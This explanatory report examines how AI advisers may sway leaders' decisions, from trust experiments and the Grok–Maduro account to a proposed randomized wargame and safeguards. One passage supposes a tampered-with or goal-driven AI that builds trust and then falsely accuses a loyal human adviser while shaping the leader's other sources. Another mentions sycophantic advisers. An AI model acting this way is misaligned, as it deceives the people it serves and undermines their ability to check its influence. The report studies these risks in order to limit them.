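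| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong, adjusted for differences between participants | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Changed answer when the source was well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer when the source was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

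The last two rows, which cover advice from both the AI and the human analyst, are the best evidence that the cadets' trust better matched what they knew about the source. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the source was well tested as when it was less tested, while testing made little difference to the young members of the public. The comparison is more reliable than the exact percentages, because the paper's text and tables give different overall rates for changing answers.

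Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. These figures probably overstate algorithm aversion, because they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet and there was nothing to reject. The cadets played 2,360 rounds, of which 44% came with AI advice. Half of those were at the easier level, which makes about 519 rounds, close to the 516 on which the reported rates are based.

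The finding about wrong advice does not have this weakness. The cadets were better at the task, so wrong advice probably contradicted them more often than it contradicted the public, yet they followed it less.

Military training may explain the difference, but the study can't show that it does. The cadets scored higher on AI background, but this had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for group membership. The members of the public also took the test about three years earlier, in 2022, and came from nine countries rather than one. The cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit. Some may one day advise a president, but their average age was under 23.

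### Why judging a strategy is different

Participants in these experiments judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, which can be checked. They knew how well they had done during practice and could compare the picture with a guide. A leader deciding how to respond to troops on the border has many possible answers and no such guide. Even afterwards, it is hard to learn how much weight the adviser deserved, because nobody can rerun the crisis.

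Tests of accuracy also can't settle how the leader should rank the country's goals. An AI adviser would give reasons and choose which options to discuss, whereas the algorithm in the experiments gave a one-word answer. Horowitz and Kahn themselves say that relatively junior personnel, not people in the White House, would identify aircraft.

These differences could lead leaders to give AI advice more or less weight than the participants did. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds because participants could not check the advice in them, and leaders usually cannot check strategic advice either. In the original survey, people changed their answers more often when the task was harder. But a leader has days rather than seconds, can ask colleagues, and may have held a view of a neighbouring state for twenty years. The experiments are most relevant to staff who check satellite images or sort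 incoming reports. Their mistakes can reach the leader as facts.

### Leaders who fear for their jobs

Insecurity may make a leader more willing to listen to a machine. Board Agenda reported in 2019 that Ingvild Müller Seljeseth, a psychologist at BI Norwegian Business School, ran three experiments with more than 500 business students. According to Kaye's *Insecure leaders won't take advice*, Seljeseth gave some participants a stable leadership position and others an unstable one, which they could lose by making a bad decision.

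When the students estimated the number of peas in a jar, stable leaders were more willing than unstable ones to accept advice from earlier participants. When they forecast share prices, unstable leaders were more likely to take advice from an algorithm than from people. They did not listen even to a prominent human expert, though stable leaders did.

Seljeseth's explanation is that insecure leaders worry about looking incapable or indecisive if they take another person's advice, but don't see a machine as a competitor. This would readily apply to a prime minister whose foreign minister wants the job, because a chatbot can't challenge for the leadership or tell a newspaper that the prime minister needed help understanding a crisis.

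However, the leaders in these experiments were students who held their positions only for a short exercise, and neither account reports how large the effect was. Leaders can also look weak if they consult a machine. When Lee Jae-myung cited Gemini, his opponents suggested replacing him with it. Leaders who feel insecure may therefore prefer to consult an AI adviser in private, where fewer people could question its answers.

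### A Taiwan crisis with an AI at the table

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, has looked at a situation closer to a leader's. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop in which technology and regional experts discussed an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The organisers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain their likely consequences.

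The experts immediately asked how the system worked and why it recommended what it did, rather than simply accepting its proposals. They also wanted to compare its recommendations with the views of the people in the room. The AI became "just another voice in the process", and the experts needed reasons to trust it. Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that an AI adviser could slow decisions, because officials would spend time checking and interpreting its output.

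Yet one expert compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there. Kissinger dominated American foreign policy under Richard Nixon, and a junior analyst would have hesitated to contradict him. Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that if officials come to see an AI as all-knowing, they may converge on its view and ignore experienced colleagues, especially when time is short. The AI could also reduce groupthink if officials used it to argue against their preferred plan.

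The two reactions may belong to different stages of experience. The experts were considering an imaginary system with no track record, so it was natural for them to question it. After a year of good forecasts, the same people might question it much less. The workshop can't show whether they would, because participants discussed one scenario and nobody measured how far their judgement moved.

### Influence that arrives through staff

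A sceptical leader can still be influenced by an AI that the staff trust. Suppose the staff put the chance of an attack at 40% and an AI adviser estimates 70%. The staff give the AI's estimate a weight of 0.6 and their own a weight of 0.4, so they report 58%. The leader, who started at 30%, gives the staff's report a weight of 0.5 and ends at 44%. Without the AI, the staff would have reported 40% and the leader would have ended at 35%. The AI has therefore raised the leader's estimate by nine points, even though the leader never used it and may not know that the staff did.

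The weights multiply along the chain:

effect on the leader = leader's weight on staff × staff's weight on AI × gap between the AI's estimate and the staff's.

Here that is 0.5 × 0.6 × 30 = 9 points. If the staff were in a hurry and passed on the AI's 70% as their own estimate, they would be giving it a weight of 1, and the leader would end at 50%. If the report went through another official before reaching the leader, and that official also gave it a weight of 0.5, the effect would be halved, unless the official had consulted the same AI.

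A leader may also count the AI's estimate twice, once through staff who used it and once by asking the AI directly. Ulf Kristersson says he uses chatbots for a second opinion. Suppose the leader who has reached 44% asks the same AI, hears 70%, and gives that answer a weight of 0.4. The leader moves to about 54%. If the staff had not used the AI, the leader would have started at 35% and reached only 49%. For a leader who reinforces the border at 50%, the staff's use of the AI has changed the decision.

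There is some direct evidence that advice passes through people in this way. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants discussed a dilemma with a chatbot and then wrote advice about it. Their advice resembled their own chatbot's messages more than it resembled messages the same model had sent to someone else about the same dilemma, so the shared subject can't explain all of the resemblance. But the researchers found no sign that using a chatbot made participants' advice more alike overall, which is mildly reassuring for a leader whose ministries all use the same supplier. The study compared wording, so it did not measure how much weight real staff would give an AI's estimate.

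### Extremely persuasive, or like any technical expert?

People who work on AI safety disagree about how large this influence could become. Some expect future AI advisers to be extremely persuasive, even if none of their individual arguments is remarkable. They imagine a system that outperforms people at every job done on a computer, but that someone has tampered with or that has acquired its own aims. Such a system could be right about hundreds of things and help a politician out of real trouble. If it then falsely claimed that a trusted human adviser was disloyal, the politician would have good reason to believe it.

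On this view, how widely the system is used matters as much as its track record. The politician might look for confirmation in a think tank's report, a remark by the chief of staff and letters from voters, without realising that the same AI had shaped all of them. A politician who insisted on checking everything would fall behind rivals who did not.

Others reply that leaders already depend on technical experts who know far more than they do and are often biased. Specialists in one kind of threat tend to exaggerate it, and leaders trust some specialists too much and others too little. These advisers have considerable influence but aren't extremely persuasive, and democracies have survived their mistakes. The sceptics expect much the same from AI, unless issues become too complicated for leaders to follow even with help from advisers who disagree.

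Supporters of the first view answer that a human expert reaches few decision-makers and covers one subject, while the leader still does most of the thinking about whom to believe. An AI that also summarised the documents and assessed the critics would do some of that thinking for the leader. The two sides are partly discussing different systems. One sceptic accepted that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to a very capable AI, but thought the cause would be its competence rather than persuasion.

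The comparison with human experts better fits the systems tested so far. Participants gave a personal AI about the same weight as a human expert, and the Carnegie group wanted to question the AI before trusting it. But these were short encounters with systems that had no long record of success and did not control participants' other sources. The case for extreme influence depends on an AI having both that record and that control, and staff who use AI to prepare a leader's briefings are already bringing the control closer.

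## How can an AI adviser's influence be measured and limited?

An AI adviser's counterfactual influence is the difference between the decision a leader makes with the adviser and the decision the same leader would have made without it. A leader faces each crisis only once, so researchers cannot observe both decisions. They have to estimate the decision without the adviser, either from records of what the leader thought before consulting it or from experiments that randomly assign who gets an adviser.

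Agreement with an adviser is much easier to observe than influence, and people often mistake it for influence. Imagine 100 leaders facing the border crisis, each with an AI adviser that recommends reinforcing the border. If 80 reinforce it, but 75 would have done so anyway, the advice raised the total by only five. A sycophantic adviser will have a very high rate of agreement because it recommends what the leader already wants.

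An adviser can also influence a leader who rejects its recommendation, for example by leaving a phone call to the neighbouring country's president off its list of options. And it can influence a leader without changing their mind, by reassuring them about a plan they were about to drop. The weight of advice, which measures how far an estimate moves, could miss both effects.

### Trump, Grok and the capture of Maduro

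*What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a TIME profile published on 1 October, reported that President Donald Trump spent hours asking Grok questions during a private meeting with Elon Musk in December 2025. According to an official who was present, Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok replied that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall. American forces seized Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026, and some Venezuelans did celebrate. Officials told TIME that Trump "came away thinking Grok was ingenious".

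In this account, Trump asked for a forecast and later admired it. El Español's *Trump preguntó a Grok, la IA de Musk* (2026) points out that TIME did not report that Grok recommended the capture. Truthout's *Trump Used Grok to Help Talk Him Into Illegal Invasion of Venezuela* goes further than the official's account supports by describing Trump as "reportedly encouraged" by Grok. Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro's kidnapping based on Grok's advice?* (2026) puts the stronger claim as a question. The story also rests on anonymous sources, and Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) notes that TIME's report included no response from the White House, Musk or his company xAI.

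The timing suggests Grok's answer had little effect on the decision. According to Axios' *How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded* (2026), planning began months earlier. Special forces trained on a replica of Maduro's home, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trump's deputy chief of staff, Stephen Miller, argued for action. Defense One (2026) quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that in early December "our force was set pending a series of aligned events", including the right day for surprise. Trump may therefore have had both advisers pressing for action and a force ready before he asked Grok anything.

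But a force can be ready before a president has finally decided to use it, and Trump could still have called the operation off. The following evidence would go a long way towards settling how much the answer mattered:

- the full log of the session, with times, which would show exactly what Trump asked and whether he also requested a recommendation;
- a dated record of when he authorised the operation and when he last reconsidered it;
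- notes of any doubts he had before the meeting, since reassurance about Venezuelan opinion could matter only if Venezuelan opinion worried him;
- the forecasts he had already received from the CIA and the State Department, because Grok added little if they had told him the same thing;
- accounts from several people of whether he mentioned Grok's answer when he discussed the operation afterwards.

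The influence was close to zero if he gave the order before the meeting and never wavered, but it may have been large if he had been hesitating for fear of a hostile population and stopped hesitating that day.

Grok's answer may have more effect on Trump's later decisions. It was a very safe forecast, because in a country of tens of millions, many people will celebrate the fall of almost any unpopular ruler. It is also compatible with Truthout's report that Venezuelan officials counted 100 deaths, people in Caracas described the attack as terrifying, and recent polls found deep dissatisfaction with Trump and the new leadership. The forecast is therefore very little evidence of Grok's accuracy, but a president who thinks Grok ingenious because of it may trust Grok more next time.

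### The tariff formula

For the American tariffs of April 2025, the AI advice is public, but nobody has shown that an official asked for it. The tariff formula divides the American trade deficit in goods with a country by American imports from that country, then halves the result, with a minimum tariff of 10%. The United States had a deficit of $17.9 billion with Indonesia on imports of about $28 billion. That gives 64%, and half of that is 32%, the tariff announced for Indonesia. The Office of the US Trade Representative published a version with two extra terms, but it set them at 4 and 0.25, which multiply to 1 and don't affect the result.

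Several chatbots gave much the same formula when people asked how to fix trade deficits. How much this match proves depends on how likely officials were to choose the formula without a chatbot. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30% chance that officials used a chatbot, and that if they did, a match was 90% likely. If officials working alone would have chosen the same formula 40% of the time, the match raises the 30% to

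(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 49%.

If they would have chosen the formula only 5% of the time, the match raises the probability to 89%. People may disagree about how much the match shows because they disagree about how obvious the formula is.

The formula may have been fairly obvious. The *Washington Post* reported soon after the announcement that it resembled a method that Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, had published during Trump's first term. The chatbot tests are also weaker than they look, because people ran them after the announcement. A chatbot that could search the web might have found the formula in the news, and a prompt asking for an easy calculation makes a simple answer more likely. A better test would put neutral questions to models available in March 2025, with web search turned off.

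Records could prove or refute AlgorithmWatch's claim that the formula came from a chatbot, though AlgorithmWatch calls it "unprovable". Officials' chatbot histories, dated drafts of the formula and the emails in which someone first proposed it would probably show where it came from. A spreadsheet that used the formula before anyone consulted a chatbot would nearly rule out the chatbot as its source.

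Even if we knew that the formula came from a chatbot, we would not know how much the chatbot influenced the decision. Trump had argued for tariffs for decades, so a chatbot's advice would not explain why he imposed them. It might explain why Indonesia's rate was 32% rather than 20%, but to judge that, we would need to know which other formulas officials were considering. If officials copied the formula but ignored the warnings that the chatbots gave with it, only part of the advice influenced them.

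An AI's influence is easier to trace when it makes a mistake that nobody else was likely to make. Truthout mentions reporting that the American military prepared a plan to board a ship from China because of a false AI-generated report that the ship carried nuclear bomb components. If that is accurate and nobody had another reason to suspect the ship, the military would not have made the plan without the AI's report.

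### A wargame to measure influence

Records can show what probably happened in one case. To find out how much an AI adviser usually changes decisions, researchers need an experiment. A wargame based on the border crisis could work like this:

1. The researchers recruit current or former officials, form teams of five and name one member of each team as leader. Every team gets the same file and the same amount of time.
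2. Before any discussion, each leader privately writes down a choice (reinforce, telephone or wait), an estimate of the chance of an attack, and the main reason for the choice.
3. A computer assigns each team at random to one of the four groups in the table below.
4. The team discusses the crisis and the leader decides.
5. The leader records the final choice and a new estimate, and says how much any brief affected the decision.

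| Group | What the team gets | Compare with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | The file alone | – | – |
| AI adviser | The file and a one-page AI brief | No adviser | The total effect of adding the brief |
| Human label | The same brief, attributed to a senior analyst | AI adviser | The effect of believing that an AI wrote it |
| Other framing | An AI brief with the same facts in a different order and wording | AI adviser | The effect of presentation |

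Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in ways nobody measured, such as how hawkish the leaders are. If 40% of leaders without an adviser reinforce the border and 60% of those with the AI brief do, the best estimate is that the brief raised the share by 20 percentage points.

The number of leaders who changed their decision could be much larger than the net change. The brief might have moved 20 in every 100 leaders towards reinforcing and none away from it. In theory, it could also have moved 60 towards it and 40 away, which would give the same totals even though every leader switched. The leaders' private first judgements help distinguish these possibilities because they show how many switched in each direction. Some leaders without an adviser will also switch after talking to their teams, so the researchers should subtract the switching in that group.

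Writing down a first judgement may itself make leaders harder to influence. The researchers could check this by letting a random half of the teams skip that step. The brief should contain only facts already in the file, since otherwise the experiment couldn't separate the adviser's influence from the effect of new information.

The human label tests only how leaders react to a source, because a real analyst would write a different brief. To find out whether an AI adviser changes decisions more than human staff do, the researchers would need a fifth group that reads a brief analysts wrote from the same file. They can also avoid lying about the label. In the *Algorithm appreciation* experiments, Logg and colleagues did this by using advice that came from both an algorithm and people. Here, an experienced analyst could review the AI's brief and sign it if they agreed with every word.

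The final step tests whether leaders notice the influence. If leaders given the AI brief reinforce much more often than the others, but nearly all of them say the brief made no difference, then asking real leaders how much they rely on AI will not produce useful answers.

None of these comparisons shows whether the influence was good. To test that, the designers could decide in advance whether the neighbour will attack, put clues in the file, and give some teams a sound brief and others a brief with a serious mistake. If the teams' way of using AI is good, the sound brief would change many decisions and the mistaken one would change few.

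### How many decisions the experiment needs

Small experiments often miss real effects. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. For two groups in which the shares choosing an option are p₁ and p₂, the number of decisions needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

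The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a change from 40% to 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.48 ÷ 0.04, or about 95 decisions per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting small effects requires far larger experiments.

| Change to detect | Decisions per group | Decisions in four groups | People, in teams of five |
|---|---|---|---|
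| 40% to 60% | 95 | 380 | 1,900 |
| 40% to 50% | 385 | 1,540 | 7,700 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 | 6,240 | 31,200 |

Each team should be counted as one decision, however many people are in it, because its members hear the same arguments and produce one answer. Counting 95 people in 19 teams as 95 decisions, rather than 19, would make the results seem far more precise than they are.

The Taiwan exercise by Lamparth and colleagues had 48 teams of experts. If these were split into four groups of 12, researchers could reliably detect only a very large difference between groups, such as 25% of teams making a given choice in one and 75% in another. If an AI adviser changes one decision in ten or twenty, a study using teams would need thousands of officials to detect the effect, and no government is likely to provide that many.

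Testing people individually is much cheaper than testing teams. Jeffrey Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and officials for his study of overconfidence. An experiment with the same number of people, split into four groups of about 473 and each deciding alone, could detect a change of around nine percentage points. This design leaves out discussion, which may correct an AI's mistakes or spread them. Researchers could use individual tests to find which kinds of brief have the most influence, then test only those on teams.

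A government could also run a trial on routine decisions by randomly withholding the AI's brief. If a minister makes 100 comparable decisions a year and sees the brief for half of them, a year's data could reveal a change of about 27 percentage points. The trial could therefore detect a minister's heavy dependence on the system, but not a modest slant.

### What existing tests leave out

In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania looked for studies that test AI on foreign policy work. They screened the titles and, where available, the abstracts of 79,954 papers and other records from 2018 to April 2026, and found 12 relevant ones, or about 0.015%. Five dealt with real foreign policy problems, including Rivera's crisis simulations and the comparison of experts and models by Lamparth and colleagues. The other seven used stand-ins such as the board game Diplomacy.

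The true number is probably somewhat higher. Pozniak and Sania cite CSIS's benchmark of foreign policy scenarios, but it is not among their 12. They also found nothing relevant in a check of 500 excluded records, but if those were a random sample, up to about 0.6% of the excluded records, or several hundred papers, could still be relevant. Governments may also have secret tests. Even so, 12 is few for a technology that governments already use.

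The paper identifies four problems with existing tests. The tests simplify too much, for example by offering a fixed list of answers or ignoring whether an agreement lasts. There is little shared public data, because states keep records of real diplomacy secret. The tests rarely measure trust, emotion or cultural sensitivity, which can decide a negotiation. Researchers also define success so differently that nobody can compare their results.

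Its most useful proposal for measuring influence is to compare people working alone, a model working alone, and people working with the model. The crisis simulations described earlier tested models by themselves or compared them with people working without AI. Those simulations can show that a model is aggressive, but its influence depends on how much officials follow its advice. Even a mild bias may matter a lot if they accept everything the model produces.

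Pozniak and Sania also recommend testing a model on separate tasks instead of asking whether it is good at foreign policy. A test of drafting options, for instance, could check whether the model includes peaceful alternatives and covers the trade-offs. This is easier to score than a whole crisis, and it would catch a model that leaves out the option to wait. But a model could pass every separate test and still mislead a leader when its outputs combine, so some tests would have to cover the whole process, from the incoming cable to the leader's decision.

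### Judging before reading the advice

A leader can reduce an AI adviser's influence by writing down a provisional decision before reading its advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this idea with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Overall, people using these designs were less likely to accept wrong suggestions than people who were simply shown the suggestion with an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a leader may soon stop using a procedure that helps.

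Judging first can also make people resist good advice. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional view before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not the AI was right. This resistance is acceptable when the AI is no better than the staff, but a serious drawback on questions where the AI forecasts much better than they do.

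AlgorithmWatch's guidelines include a similar step in an invented example. Before opening a chatbot, an official preparing a brief on traffic congestion lists the people affected, their interests and the main trade-offs, and sends the list to a manager. The official marks everything added afterwards, so the manager can see which ideas came after the chatbot was used. This might take half an hour. A leader in a hurry could write down a choice and one reason in a minute. The note is better kept private, because a leader who has announced a view to the Cabinet will find it embarrassing to change it.

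### Consulting several models

Asking several models, or one model in several ways, takes little effort because software can do most of the work. AlgorithmWatch recommends swap tests, in which an official changes the stated audience or the source of an argument and checks whether the conclusion changes. In the organisation's own experiments, such changes sometimes reversed a model's assessment of the evidence. These results show that swap tests can expose a slant, but not that officials who use them make better decisions.

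Several models can still make the same error, and five similar answers may make a leader too confident. The guidelines advise teams to treat similar chatbot answers as a sign of shared influence, not as a consensus. Staff may also keep asking until a model supports the minister. In the Korean dispute over Cabinet attendance, both sides found support in the same chatbot. Staff can prevent this by choosing the models and prompts before they see any answers, and by keeping all the answers.

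### Appointing a critic

Most of the evidence that critics help comes from human groups. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) found that, in groups of employees and managers, real disagreement among members did more than an assigned devil's advocate to stop the group from looking only for information that supported its first preference. This fits the reasoning behind multiple advocacy, in which advisers who sincerely favour different policies argue in front of the leader.

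A language model can write the case against a plan in seconds and has no career to risk. In an experiment by Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues (2024), a language model argued against another AI's recommendation while a group was deciding. This approach showed some promise in helping groups judge when to rely on the recommendation. But a leader can dismiss an AI critic even more easily than Lyndon Johnson dismissed George Ball, since everyone knows the model was told to object. The model would probably be more useful for helping an official who really opposes the plan to prepare a case.

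### Showing sources and omitted options

Explaining an AI's recommendations doesn't necessarily keep people from accepting wrong ones. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. But when Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with an AI's help, explanations reduced overreliance if they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze.

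In a brief, a link to the exact sentence in an ambassador's cable is therefore likely to help more than three paragraphs on why the recommendation is sound. Extra material could even backfire, since people find a model more persuasive when it makes more factual claims.

A brief can also list the options its writer rejected, with a reason for each, and the strongest fact against the recommendation. The brief that favoured sending two brigades would then have had to mention the clash that killed eleven soldiers. This takes a few lines. An AI can draft the list, but somebody who has read the original file should check it, because the list will omit any option the model did not generate. Even a careful official may not notice a missing option. In the traffic example from AlgorithmWatch, the official tries many prompts, and the manager still thinks the chatbot may have had too much influence on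 the first shortlist.

### Keeping records and training people

The guidelines make one named person responsible for how a team uses a chatbot and another for checking it. The first person keeps a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what the team accepted or doubted, and which other ways of framing the problem it considered. If there is no record, the checker sends the work back. Not every prompt needs a record, and copying data into a table would normally be exempt.

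Nobody has yet shown that this advice leads to better decisions. AlgorithmWatch itself asks whether documentation changes behaviour or just creates paperwork. A tired official could easily fill in the form after accepting everything the chatbot produced. But records are the only safeguard discussed here that would let an investigator reconstruct an AI's influence later, and a few dated pages might have settled both the Grok and tariff cases.

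The evidence for training is somewhat better. In Friedman's survey, two minutes of reading about overconfidence slightly improved officials' judgements. In the Good Judgment Project, Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training made volunteers' forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate. Neither study trained people to use AI. A short course on chatbots could increase reliance, since in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, people with a moderate background in AI changed their answers most often. Practice with feedback seems more promising than a lecture. AlgorithmWatch recommends that teams regularly review samples of their chatbot-assisted work, which would show officials the mistakes they had missed.

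### Secrecy and lack of time

Officials will object that they can't discuss secret plans with several chatbots or write down everything they asked. The Maduro case shows that this worry is reasonable. A question asked weeks before the surprise raid about how Venezuelans would react to their president's capture would have been extremely valuable to Maduro's government if it had leaked from the AI supplier.

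Governments can reduce this risk by using systems they have approved for secret work, and the American government seems to have more than one. El Español reports that the Pentagon's head of AI said the Pentagon had used a government version of Grok during the Iran war. According to Truthout, the Pentagon also reportedly used Anthropic's Claude to help plan the Venezuelan operation. So comparing models is possible even for some military planning, though each extra supplier is another possible source of leaks.

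Even if the records are secret, inspectors with security clearance could read them, and the government could publish them years later, as it has with records of Cold War meetings. Pozniak and Sania suggest testing systems on invented scenarios that reveal no classified information, and restricting the most sensitive tests to expert panels. A harder problem is that officials who expect an inspection may move their questions to a private phone. Officials would probably keep more honest records under a rule with few exceptions and a very short form than under a more demanding rule.

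Lack of time is a strong objection when missiles may be in the air. Nobody should be doing paperwork at that point, so staff would have to choose and test the models, prompts and format of the brief beforehand. The leader could still take a minute to write down a first choice, and an aide could ask for the best case against it.

Many important decisions leave much more time than that. Kennedy's advisers discussed the Bay of Pigs for weeks, and American forces prepared the raid on Caracas for months. An afternoon spent comparing models and listening to a critic adds little delay to a decision that takes weeks. AlgorithmWatch expects some politicians to complain that safeguards add work and friction, but argues that some friction is essential to democracy.
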